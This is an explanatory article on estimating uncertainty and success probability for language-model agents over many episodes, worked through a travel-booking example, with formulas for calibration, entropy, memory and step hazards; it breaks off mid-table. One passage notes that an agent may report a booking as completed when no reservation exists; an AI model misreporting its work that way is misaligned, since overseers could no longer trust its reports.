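# Uncertainty in language-model agents that act over many episodes

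## What are steps, episodes and uncertainty estimates?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as GPT or Claude, chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use such agents to repair code, answer customers, look up records and place orders. Agents make mistakes, and some are costly or hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or deleting a file. Uncertainty quantification means estimating the probability of a mistake, if possible early enough for someone to act on it.

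Most of the methods come from research on single questions and single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gathers 120 papers on the subject and reports almost no work on agents from before 2024. Because the work on agents is so recent, papers still use the same words for different things.

### One booking, step by step

One example is a travel-booking agent that serves the same company for months. An employee writes that she has to be in Lisbon on Tuesday. The agent asks when she needs to return, and she answers, "Thursday evening." The agent then looks up her traveller profile and the company's fare limit, searches for flights, reserves a seat, pays and sends her a confirmation.

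A step is one action by the agent together with the observation that follows it. The question about the return date and the employee's reply make one step; the flight search and the list of fares make another. An episode is one task from the first request to its end, and it finishes in success or failure. The full record of actions and observations in an episode is its trajectory. Lin and colleagues write a trajectory of n steps as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action and each o is an observation. The history hₜ is the trajectory through step t.

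Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, model each step as two random draws. The action is drawn from the language model, given the log so far, and the observation is drawn from the user or tool, given the action and the state of the environment, so two identical requests can lead to different trajectories. The state consists of the conversation log, which the agent sees in full, and the booking database, which it sees only through what its tools return. The agent can therefore be wrong about the database without any sign of it in the log.

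The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a completed booking, when the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. A check that does not rely on the agent's own judgement, such as looking for the reservation in the database, is called a verifier. Let Y = 1 if the episode succeeds and Y = 0 if it fails. The reliability of an episode is the probability that Y = 1, given what has happened so far, and R̂(hₜ) is an estimate of it after step t.

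Other authors use different terms or define these ones differently. Many say "turn" instead of "step". Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and defines the agent as the model plus its harness, the surrounding code that feeds the model inputs and runs its tools. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), an episode is the unit after which the agent receives feedback and updates itself, so an employee who writes back to correct her dates may start a second episode within the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" for a range of an agent's properties, including how consistently it behaves across runs and how much harm its failures do. We need the narrower sense, a probability of success, for the mathematics.

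### What one episode leaves for the next

A series of episodes is several episodes handled by the same agent, with something carried over between them. Running one test task twenty times from a clean start does not make a series in this sense. The booking agent's months of service do, and several things can persist from one trip to the next:

- Raw records: the harness can store old trajectories and show the agent last month's Lisbon booking when a new request for Lisbon arrives.
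- Lessons, which are rules, summaries or skills inferred from past episodes. "This airline's search returns only the first twenty fares; ask for the next page" is a lesson.
- Changed databases. Reservations, seat preferences and passport numbers stay in the company's systems after the episode ends, correct or not.
- Changed tools, as when the airline alters its search interface, or the agent writes a small fare-comparison script and keeps it.
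- Updated weights, the numerical parameters of the model itself, if the developer trains the model further on what happened.

The agent's memory consists of raw records and lessons, stored outside the model's weights and given to the model as text in later episodes. Unlike a raw record, a lesson involves a judgement about what the record means. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, extract one to three short lessons from each trajectory, then merge them into a smaller set of guidelines, each with a count of the lessons it came from. *From Memory to Skills* attaches a trigger condition to each stored skill and adds the skill's text to the prompt only when the current situation meets that condition.

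Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the whole process as a recurrence. If Πⱼ is the agent during task j (its model, prompts, memory, tools and control flow), τⱼ the trajectory and rⱼ the feedback, then

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ),

where f is whatever procedure updates the agent. The feedback may come from the environment, but it may also come from inside, for instance from the agent's own confidence. The recurrence covers changes to the agent. It leaves out the databases, which belong to the environment, and they can link episodes just as well: an agent with no memory at all will still read the wrong passport number that it typed into a profile in March.

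Oh and colleagues limit their formulation to a single episode. They say that a theory of many episodes would have to include, among other things, changes in tools, memory and model parameters.

### Three ways to get a number

An estimator is a procedure that outputs a number for confidence or uncertainty. The basic kinds use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own stated confidence.

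A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking from among them. The probabilities of the tokens it picked serve as a confidence score that needs no extra computation. Multiplying them together penalises long texts, so *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean, exp((1/m) Σ ln ℓᵢ), for m tokens with probabilities ℓᵢ. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean 0.71. The score also depends on wording. "The 9.40 on Tuesday" and "Tuesday's 9.40 flight" name the same flight but divide the probability between them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats this confusion as basic to language models. The larger obstacle for agents is that the leading commercial models mostly withhold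 token probabilities, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. In the interface that Anthropic provides for software written for OpenAI's models, the corresponding field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

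A developer can estimate a model's confidence from its text alone by measuring agreement among repeated samples. The developer gives the model the same input n times and calculates the share of samples that give the most common answer. If the booking agent is asked ten times which flight to reserve and picks the 9.40 flight seven times, its confidence is 0.7. For free-text answers, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group when each implies the other, then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. The entropy is zero when all samples agree and rises as they disagree more. Equivalence is harder to judge for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same call made twice can return different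 results because the environment has changed. Repeated sampling also takes many model calls. Ten samples at each of twenty steps require two hundred calls for one trip, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) rules out the method for interactive agents for this reason. Sampling whole episodes is even less practical, because the developer needs a copy of the booking system in which ten purchases do no damage.

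The third kind of estimator prompts the model to state its own confidence. In the version used in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, the model receives the question and its own answer and replies with a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. An agent can add such a number to every action with a few extra tokens, through any interface that returns text. But the model generates the number like any other text, so nothing ensures that answers rated "0.8" are correct 80% of the time, and the number can change with the wording of the prompt. A related method, usually written P(True), shows the model its answer and uses the probability of "True" as the next token, so it requires access to token probabilities.

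Access to the model therefore largely determines which estimators can be used, however accurate they are. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) could apply 27 estimators to open-weight models, including some that read the model's internal activations, but only eight to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Calibration and discrimination

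A confidence score, however it is produced, can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the episodes given a score of 0.8 succeed. The second is discrimination, which means that successes tend to receive higher scores than failures. Three measures are standard.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average forecast c̄ₖ and the share of successes ȳₖ, and it averages the gaps in proportion to the number of forecasts nₖ in each bin:

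ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |ȳₖ − c̄ₖ|.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half:

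AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻).

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose that ten bookings end in six successes and four failures, and that three invented forecasters give each booking a probability of success beforehand.

| Bookings | Outcome | Base-rate forecaster | Graded forecaster | Inflated forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | success | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | failure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
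| 6–7 | success | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 8–10 | failure | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The base-rate forecaster gives every booking the overall success rate, 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten bookings succeed, but it can't help the company decide which bookings to check. If the company sends every booking with an estimate below some threshold to a human travel manager, the manager receives either all ten or none. With the graded forecaster and a threshold of 0.5, the manager receives five bookings, including three of the four failures.

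The inflated forecaster ranks every success above every failure, but its probabilities are badly off. It gives 0.85 to four bookings that all fail, and its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 0.6 forecaster, which uses no information about individual trips. Inaccurate probabilities are easier to fix than a missing ranking. A developer with enough past outcomes can replace 0.95 and 0.85 with the success rates observed for each, but relabelling a constant 0.6 can't produce a ranking.

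The Brier score reflects both faults, and a decomposition Murphy published in 1973 separates them. The score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart. Here the base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The graded forecaster has no penalty and a credit of 0.04, while the inflated one has the maximum credit of 0.24 but a penalty of 0.29.

Conventions can change these figures considerably. With five bins instead of ten, the inflated forecaster's two values fall into the same bin and its ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31, even with the same forecasts. AUROC also depends on how ties are counted. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts them as half, as above, but the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins. Under that formula, the base-rate forecaster would score 0 and the graded forecaster 0.50, which looks like chance. Models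 that state their confidence in round numbers produce many ties, so an AUROC is hard to interpret unless the rule for ties is given.

These methods come from question answering, where a single probability can determine whether to show a single answer. The booking agent spends money partway through an episode, so an estimate given with its final message comes too late to stop the payment. The correct estimate also changes before the payment, as the employee's reply removes a doubt about the return date and a search that times out adds a new one. Some of the uncertainty is about the employee's wishes and the airline's system, which a score for the model's own text does not measure directly. Researchers disagree about which kinds of uncertainty an estimate should separate. A probability for one booking in March also does not cover what happens in June, when the agent reads the lesson it drew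 from that booking and acts on it.

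## What should an agent's uncertainty estimate describe?

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself, and extra data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, and more data can reduce it. If the booking agent has never seen the company's fare limit, its uncertainty about the limit is epistemic. Its uncertainty about whether fog will delay a flight next month is aleatoric.

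The division has an exact form in terms of entropy. Suppose that several versions of a model remain plausible after training. Let θ stand for one version, x for the input and y for the answer, so that p(y | x, θ) is the probability that version θ gives to answer y. Then, as Lin and colleagues set it out,

H(Eθ[p(y | x, θ)]) = Eθ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x),

where H is entropy and Eθ is the average over the plausible versions. The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average entropy within each version is the aleatoric part. The mutual information I, which measures how much knowing the right version would reveal about the answer, is the epistemic part.

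Two equally plausible versions of the model are asked whether a fare is refundable. If both give "yes" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no", their average probability of "yes" is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

An agent usually runs on a single set of weights, so there is only one θ to average over and the epistemic term is zero, however much the model has learned. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then counts all remaining uncertainty as part of the task, even where missing knowledge is the cause. Researchers therefore approximate the plausible versions of the model, for instance by training several small sets of add-on weights.

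### Do the two kinds hold apart?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers give both terms contradictory definitions. In their simplest example, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and training has ruled out all candidate models except two, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the plausible models, which makes it maximal here. Others require it to shrink as the set of plausible models shrinks, which makes it close to zero, since only two of infinitely many remain. A definition based on distance from the training data gives no answer without more information.

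"Irreducible" is just as ambiguous. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains no matter how much data they collect. Whether that error counts as irreducible depends on whether they are allowed to switch to a curve.

The estimates also overlap in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, where 1 would mean that both put all inputs in the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the standard test of an epistemic estimate. The comparison included image classifiers, so the figures are a warning about estimators in general and don't measure language-model agents. Poor estimators could produce such correlations even if the underlying quantities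 were distinct.

When the employee first writes, the booking agent cannot know her return date. No model could predict it reliably from her message alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask her, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues follow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that the label depends on what the modeller intends to reduce. On that view, uncertainty about the date is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and aleatoric afterwards. Kirchhof and colleagues propose research on incomplete requests, follow-up questions and verbal explanations of uncertainty in place of the two numbers.

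Young (2026) proves part of this complaint in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin determines the answer to one kind of question, but all the training data concern another kind, which the coin doesn't affect. The mutual-information formula classifies all of the uncertainty about the coin, one bit, as epistemic. More of the same training data never reduces that uncertainty, but a single example of the first kind of question removes it completely. The standard measure and the standard definition therefore can't both be right. Similarly, ten thousand records of old fares may contain nothing about the refund rule for a new fare class, but the agent can learn the rule by looking it up once.

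Young's solution is to specify what kind of data would reduce the uncertainty. This gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. These categories resolve most of the puzzle about the return date. Past bookings can't reveal the date but asking a question can, and these claims don't conflict once we specify the source of information for each.

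An agent's uncertainty can change from aleatoric to epistemic while the total amount stays the same. Young gives an example with two independent fair coins and a sensor that reports only whether they match. Before the report, learning the first coin's result would not reduce the agent's uncertainty about the second, so that 1 bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. After the report, the agent could work out the second coin's result from the first, so the same 1 bit is now epistemic.

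Kirchhof and colleagues still partly defend the split. They accept that the terms communicate a rough intention and that the distinction matters during training, when developers choose which examples to label next. They ask authors to state which definition they use. *Uncovering Confident Failures* makes a more practical case for the split. Agreement among a model's own samples is a common proxy for aleatoric uncertainty, but it fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. The paper's proposed epistemic term compares answers across a small group of similarly sized models, and it rises when answers differ more between models than within each model's own samples. This can catch an error that repeated sampling of one model misses, unless the other models make the same error. Young cautions that in groups of networks that share a training procedure, disagreement can fall to zero while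 real uncertainty remains.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and deriving each uncertainty measure from a decision and its loss. This seems the better starting point for agents, because different kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* applies a simple version of this idea. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the chosen action advances the task and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seems. Given the request "find me a shirt", an agent that is unsure because many shirts look alike has reason to choose carefully, while one that is unsure because the user gave no size has reason to ask.

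### Uncertainty about the whole trajectory

Oh and colleagues define an agent's uncertainty without using the aleatoric and epistemic labels. They start from the probability of everything that happens in an episode, including what users and tools return. Their symbols are:

- E₀, the task specification, and O₀, the user's first request;
- Aᵢ, the agent's action at step i;
- Oᵢ, the observation that follows it;
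- Eᵢ, the environment state, which combines the conversation log with the database;
- π, the language model that chooses the actions.

Each step then has three parts:

Aᵢ ~ Pπ(· | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁),  Eᵢ = g(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ),  Oᵢ ~ P(· | Aᵢ, Eᵢ).

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and g is a fixed rule that adds to the log and makes any change to the database. Multiplying the probabilities of the draws gives the probability of a trajectory with T steps:

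P(τ) = P(E₀, O₀) · ∏ᵢ Pπ(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) · P(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ), for i = 1 to T.

The state has no separate factor because the rule g is deterministic. Oh and colleagues note that real systems can also change at random.

Suppose that the booking agent asks for the return date with probability 0.9, the employee answers "Thursday" with probability 0.5, and the agent then chooses the 9.40 flight with probability 1/3. Leaving aside the first request and the other steps, this sequence has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.15. Taking −log₂ of each number turns the product into a sum: 0.15 + 1 + 1.58 = 2.74 bits of surprise (after rounding). The same step gives the general formula,

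U(τ) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)],

where U can be the surprise at what actually happened or the entropy, which is the expected surprise. This is the chain rule, and it splits the total into uncertainty about the request, the actions and the observations. Most earlier work on language models measures only one of these terms, the uncertainty of a single answer given a question.

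The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent doesn't know how likely a user was to write a particular reply. Oh and colleagues tried using the agent's own model to estimate this likelihood on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. The resulting distribution differed markedly from that of the model that had written the user's messages. A separate model instructed to predict the user's next message came closer in many cases.

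Oh and colleagues also require a good estimate to be lower, on average, for successful trajectories than for failed ones. The chain rule doesn't ensure this, because it adds up how unpredictable the actions and observations are, and an unpredictable episode can still succeed.

### When several actions are right

Suppose that three flights to Lisbon meet the employee's request and the fare limit equally well, and that the agent picks each with probability 1/3. The entropy of its choice is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The choice adds no risk at all, since every option leads to a correct booking. Small changes to the example separate entropy from risk completely:

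| What the agent does | Action entropy | Chance of a wrong booking |
|---|---|---|
| Picks among three suitable flights at random | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Picks at random among three flights, one of them over the fare limit | 1.58 bits | 1/3 |
| Always picks the flight over the fare limit | 0 bits | 1 |

Oh and colleagues list this difficulty among their open problems, because high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent doesn't know the right action or that several actions are right.

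Grouping actions by their consequences removes the false alarms caused by harmless variety. If A is the chosen flight and G records whether it is suitable, then H(A) = H(G) + H(A | G). When an agent picks evenly among three suitable flights, H(G) is zero and all 1.58 bits are harmless. If one of the three flights is over the limit, H(G) is 0.92 bits and the other 0.67 bits are harmless. But H(G) is also zero for an agent that always picks the unsuitable flight, so grouping doesn't detect consistent mistakes. It also requires someone to know which actions have the same consequences, which may be as hard as knowing which ones are right.

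Existing methods use cruder groups. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates entropy over 17 permitted actions (16 tool calls and one reply to the user), so it doesn't count differences in wording. Booking any of the three flights would then count as the same action, "book", and the entropy would be zero even if one of them broke the fare limit. The paper warns that a concentrated distribution doesn't show that the behaviour is correct, and it interprets changes in entropy together with the most likely action.

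*GraphACM* (2026) compares actions across several sampled runs of a task to predict whether the agent will succeed. Its average AUROC was 0.811 when two actions had to match in both name and arguments, and 0.794 when only the names had to match. The better rule depended on the environment. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, "go to" made up 41–60% of steps, so the destination mattered. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the agents used 173–227 different commands, and matching names alone did slightly better. Agreement between actions can therefore help predict success, even though it isn't a measure of success.

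### The probability of success

For Lin and colleagues, the estimate should describe the episode's outcome, expressed as its reliability. They require the estimate R̂(hₜ) to be calibrated separately at every step t, among the trajectories that reach that step. Suppose 90% of episodes given an estimate of 0.8 at step 5 succeed, but only 70% of those given 0.8 at step 20 do. If there are equal numbers of each, the estimates look perfectly calibrated on average, even though they are too low at step 5 and too high at step 20.

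This target handles the three flights correctly. Choosing among suitable flights doesn't change the probability of success, while consistently breaking the fare limit lowers it. Lin and colleagues conclude that a sum of step entropies is well defined but does not estimate success. They also show that combining step confidences into a probability for the episode raises separate problems.

The weakness of a probability of success is that it doesn't identify the remedy. Two bookings may both have a 0.6 probability of success, one because the return date is missing and the other because the payment service is unreliable. For this reason Lin and colleagues keep a separate list of sources of uncertainty, which includes the two classical kinds (epistemic and aleatoric), tools and environments, errors accumulated over earlier steps, and messages from other agents. These categories overlap, since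 doubt about a tool is epistemic if the agent doesn't know how reliable the tool is and aleatoric if the tool is noisy.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also focus on the outcome, and they propose a way to keep the estimate up to date. They assign the job to the controller, the part of the system that decides which model or tool to call next. The controller holds a posterior, meaning a probability that it revises by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Lin and colleagues describe the proposal as one in which every component reports a posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues ask for less: language models and tools can remain ordinary predictors, and the controller treats their messages as evidence. If bₜ(y) is its belief in outcome y after message zₜ from source i, the update is

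bₜ(y) ∝ bₜ₋₁(y) · pᵢ(zₜ | y)^α,

where pᵢ(zₜ | y) is the probability of that message when the outcome is y, and α is a weight for the source's reliability.

Suppose the controller gives a booking a 0.70 chance of success and calls a checking model. In past records, the checker approved 90% of good bookings and 30% of bad ones. Its approval raises the probability to 0.875 at full weight (α = 1), or to 0.80 at half weight (α = 0.5). If the controller calls the same checker again and counts a second approval at full weight too, the probability rises from 0.875 to 0.95, although the checker may only be repeating its first judgement. Papamarkou and colleagues warn about this dependence and recommend smaller weights for related sources.

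The controller can also assign probabilities to possible causes. Their example is a system failure with three possible explanations, and for the booking agent it could be two possible return dates. These probabilities indicate which question to ask, which a single probability of success does not. But someone has to estimate how each source behaves when the outcome is good and when it is bad, and this requires records with known outcomes. Lin and colleagues found no agent in their 120 papers that implements the design, so its advantages are still theoretical.

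An estimate of the probability that an episode succeeds is better for deciding whether to trust it than the quantities that Oh and colleagues define. Those quantities are still useful as inputs to that estimate and for describing where the randomness enters.

### Adding memory to the formula

Oh and colleagues' formula covers a single episode, but one case in their appendix partly extends it to a series of episodes. The case is Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), a method in which an agent retries a failed task after a language model has written feedback on the earlier attempt. Oh and colleagues model this by adding the stored feedback to the initial state of the next attempt.

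The following extension is made here and does not appear in their paper. It applies the same idea to a series of different tasks and treats the writing of memory as a random event of its own. Let Mⱼ be the agent's memory at the start of episode j, τⱼ the trajectory and rⱼ the feedback on it. For a series of J episodes,

P(series | M₁) = ∏ⱼ P(τⱼ | Mⱼ) · P(rⱼ | τⱼ, Mⱼ) · P(Mⱼ₊₁ | Mⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ), for j = 1 to J.

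Within each episode, the probability of the trajectory is the same product as before, except that the model now also conditions each action on the memory: Pπ(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Mⱼ). The feedback has its own factor because it can be wrong, for instance when the agent grades its own work. The last factor describes what the agent writes, merges or deletes in memory.

This version assumes that the model's weights and the tools stay fixed, that new requests don't depend on earlier episodes, and that the database starts afresh in each episode. A fuller version would carry the database, as well as the memory, from one episode to the next.

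The chain rule still applies, with two more terms per episode, one for the feedback and one for the memory update. If the harness simply stores the full trajectory, the memory term is zero, because the update is certain once the episode is over. If a model writes a lesson instead, the update adds entropy, because the model could write different lessons from the same record. As with the three flights, this entropy does not track risk. It increases when the model could word the same good lesson in two ways, even though the choice of wording is harmless, and it is zero when the model always draws the same false lesson.

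### Four things to estimate

Once episodes share a memory, an agent's uncertainty can refer to at least four quantities. An invented example shows how much they can differ. The booking agent has stored its lesson about requesting the next page of fares from an airline's search. The lesson has a 0.8 chance of being correct. Each booking succeeds with probability 0.95 if the lesson is correct and 0.55 if it is wrong. The lesson stays in memory for the next 20 bookings, which are otherwise independent. The agent is about to run a fare search, which has a 0.98 chance of returning the requested page.

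| Target | Value in the example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the next step | 0.98 | A label for that step |
| Success of the current episode | 0.87 | A verifier at the end of the episode |
| Number of failures in the series | 2.6 expected in 20 bookings; 29% chance of none | Verified outcomes from many such series |
| Correctness of one stored memory | 0.80 | A direct test of the lesson |

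A step can succeed in an episode that fails. If an agent pays for the wrong flight and the payment goes through, the payment step has succeeded. An uncertainty estimate for individual steps therefore depends on a definition of step success. Few datasets supply one; Oh and colleagues examined 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that label every turn.

The figure for the current episode averages over both possibilities for the lesson, so it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. It also gives the right average for the series, 20 × 0.13 = 2.6 expected failures, but not the right spread. If the 20 bookings were independent, the chance of no failures would be 0.87²⁰, or about 6%. With the shared lesson it is 29%, because a correct lesson helps every booking and a wrong one causes nine failures on average. A company that wants to know how bad the next month could be needs the distribution for the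 series, even if it has a well-calibrated estimate for each trip.

We also need to define when a memory is correct. A raw record is correct if it matches what happened, and a lesson is correct if its rule holds where the agent applies it. A lesson can therefore be right for one airline and wrong for another, or become wrong when the airline changes its website. Few methods estimate whether a memory is correct. Lin and colleagues label 31 of their 120 papers "memory", but only four of those have memory as their sole stage, and 20 also concern retrieval.

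Outcomes provide some evidence about whether a lesson is correct. In the example, one verified failure lowers the probability that the lesson is correct from 0.80 to 0.31, while one success instead raises it to 0.87. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest keeping similar posteriors for the competence of tools and agents from task to task. But some lessons prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct them. If the agent concludes that an airline's payment page never works and stops using that airline, its bookings with other airlines provide no evidence about whether the page works. In Young's terms, only data from a different source can reduce this uncertainty, so someone has to try the page again.

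## Can step-by-step confidence be combined into confidence in a whole episode?

If an agent gives a confidence of 0.95 to each of ten steps, multiplying them gives an estimate of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for the whole episode. This assumes that the episode succeeds if and only if every step does, so Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_T, where T is the number of steps, Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and Yₜ is 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate can be wrong even if this assumption holds and the step confidences are perfectly calibrated.

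### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong confidence for an episode. In their example, an agent takes two steps, which both succeed if a hidden coin toss lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an estimator that always gives 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each step. The product is 1/4, but the episode succeeds with probability 1/2.

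Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The estimator is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the episode never succeeds. Since the step confidences are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

For two steps, the missing information is a single number, the correlation ρ between their outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

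P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. If the steps were independent, it would be 0.81. However the steps depend on each other, it must lie between 0.80 and 0.90.

With three or more steps, each step's success probability and the correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the probability that the whole episode succeeds. For example, suppose an episode has three steps that must all succeed, and their outcomes depend on two fair coin tosses. Step 1 succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step 2 if the second lands heads, and step 3 if the two match. Any two of these steps are independent, so every correlation is zero. Each step succeeds with probability 1/2, so multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8. But step 3 always succeeds when steps 1 and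 2 do, so the episode succeeds with probability 1/4.

### The hazard

A product of step probabilities is exact if each one takes the earlier steps into account. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1) = P(Y₁ = 1) · P(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1),

and each further step adds one more factor of the same kind. The hazard λₜ is the probability that step t fails, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The reliability of the whole episode is then

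R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

however the steps depend on one another. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second factor is 0.855/0.9 = 0.95. The second step fails 10% of the time overall, but its hazard is only 5%. In the coin example, the second hazard is 0 when both steps need heads and 1 when they need opposite results.

Hazards are hard to estimate. The booking agent's log may contain a misread date with no sign that it is wrong, so a monitor can't confirm from the log that all earlier steps succeeded. Data on late steps are also scarce. With a constant hazard of 5%, only about 81 of 1,000 recorded episodes reach step 50 without an error, and about four of those fail there. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer with enough labelled episodes may do better by modelling episode success directly.

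### Why average success rates give too low a product

Suppose that half of all trips are easy, and their steps never fail. The other half are hard, and each step fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Averaged over all trips, each step succeeds 90% of the time. For a 20-step trip, the product of these averages is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The true success rate is 51%, because all the easy trips succeed and about 1% of the hard ones do.

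The product is too low because it spreads the failures evenly over all trips, when they are concentrated in the hard ones. If an estimator recognised hard trips and gave each step 1.0 on an easy trip and 0.8 on a hard one, the product of its confidences would be correct. Dependence between steps makes the product wrong only when the step confidences miss something that the steps have in common.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the error. Let pₖ be the average success rate of step k over all episodes, and let qₖ = 1 − λₖ be its success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded. The product of the q's is exact. Replacing them with p's one at a time changes the result by at most |qₖ − pₖ| each time, since all the other factors are at most 1. Therefore

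|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

Each gap has an exact form,

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁),

where Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and success at all the steps before it. Lin and colleagues call ρₖ the prefix coupling. In the two-step example the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.05, and the actual error of 0.045 is within it.

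The limit is of little use for long episodes because its last square root grows as fewer episodes remain free of errors. That square root is 1/3 when 90% of episodes are still free of errors, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are. For 20 steps with a success rate of 0.9 each, a coupling of about 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit above 1 gives no information.

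If the coupling is positive, as we would expect when early mistakes cause later ones, then each qₖ is larger than pₖ, and the product of average success rates underestimates the episode's success rate at any length. Positive dependence therefore can't explain why an agent's multiplied confidences overestimate its success. The cause has to lie in the confidences themselves, and the simplest explanation is that they are too high.

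### What counts as a failed step

All of this presupposes a rule for labelling steps. One option is to ask whether the step met its local goal, and another is to ask whether the episode can still succeed afterwards. The two come apart when the booking agent writes down the wrong day for a trip and the company won't pay for a second ticket:

| Step | Local goal met? | Success still possible? |
|---|---|---|
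| Records Wednesday instead of Tuesday | no | yes |
| Finds the cheapest Wednesday flight | yes | yes |
| Pays for a non-refundable ticket | yes | no |
| Sends the confirmation | yes | no |

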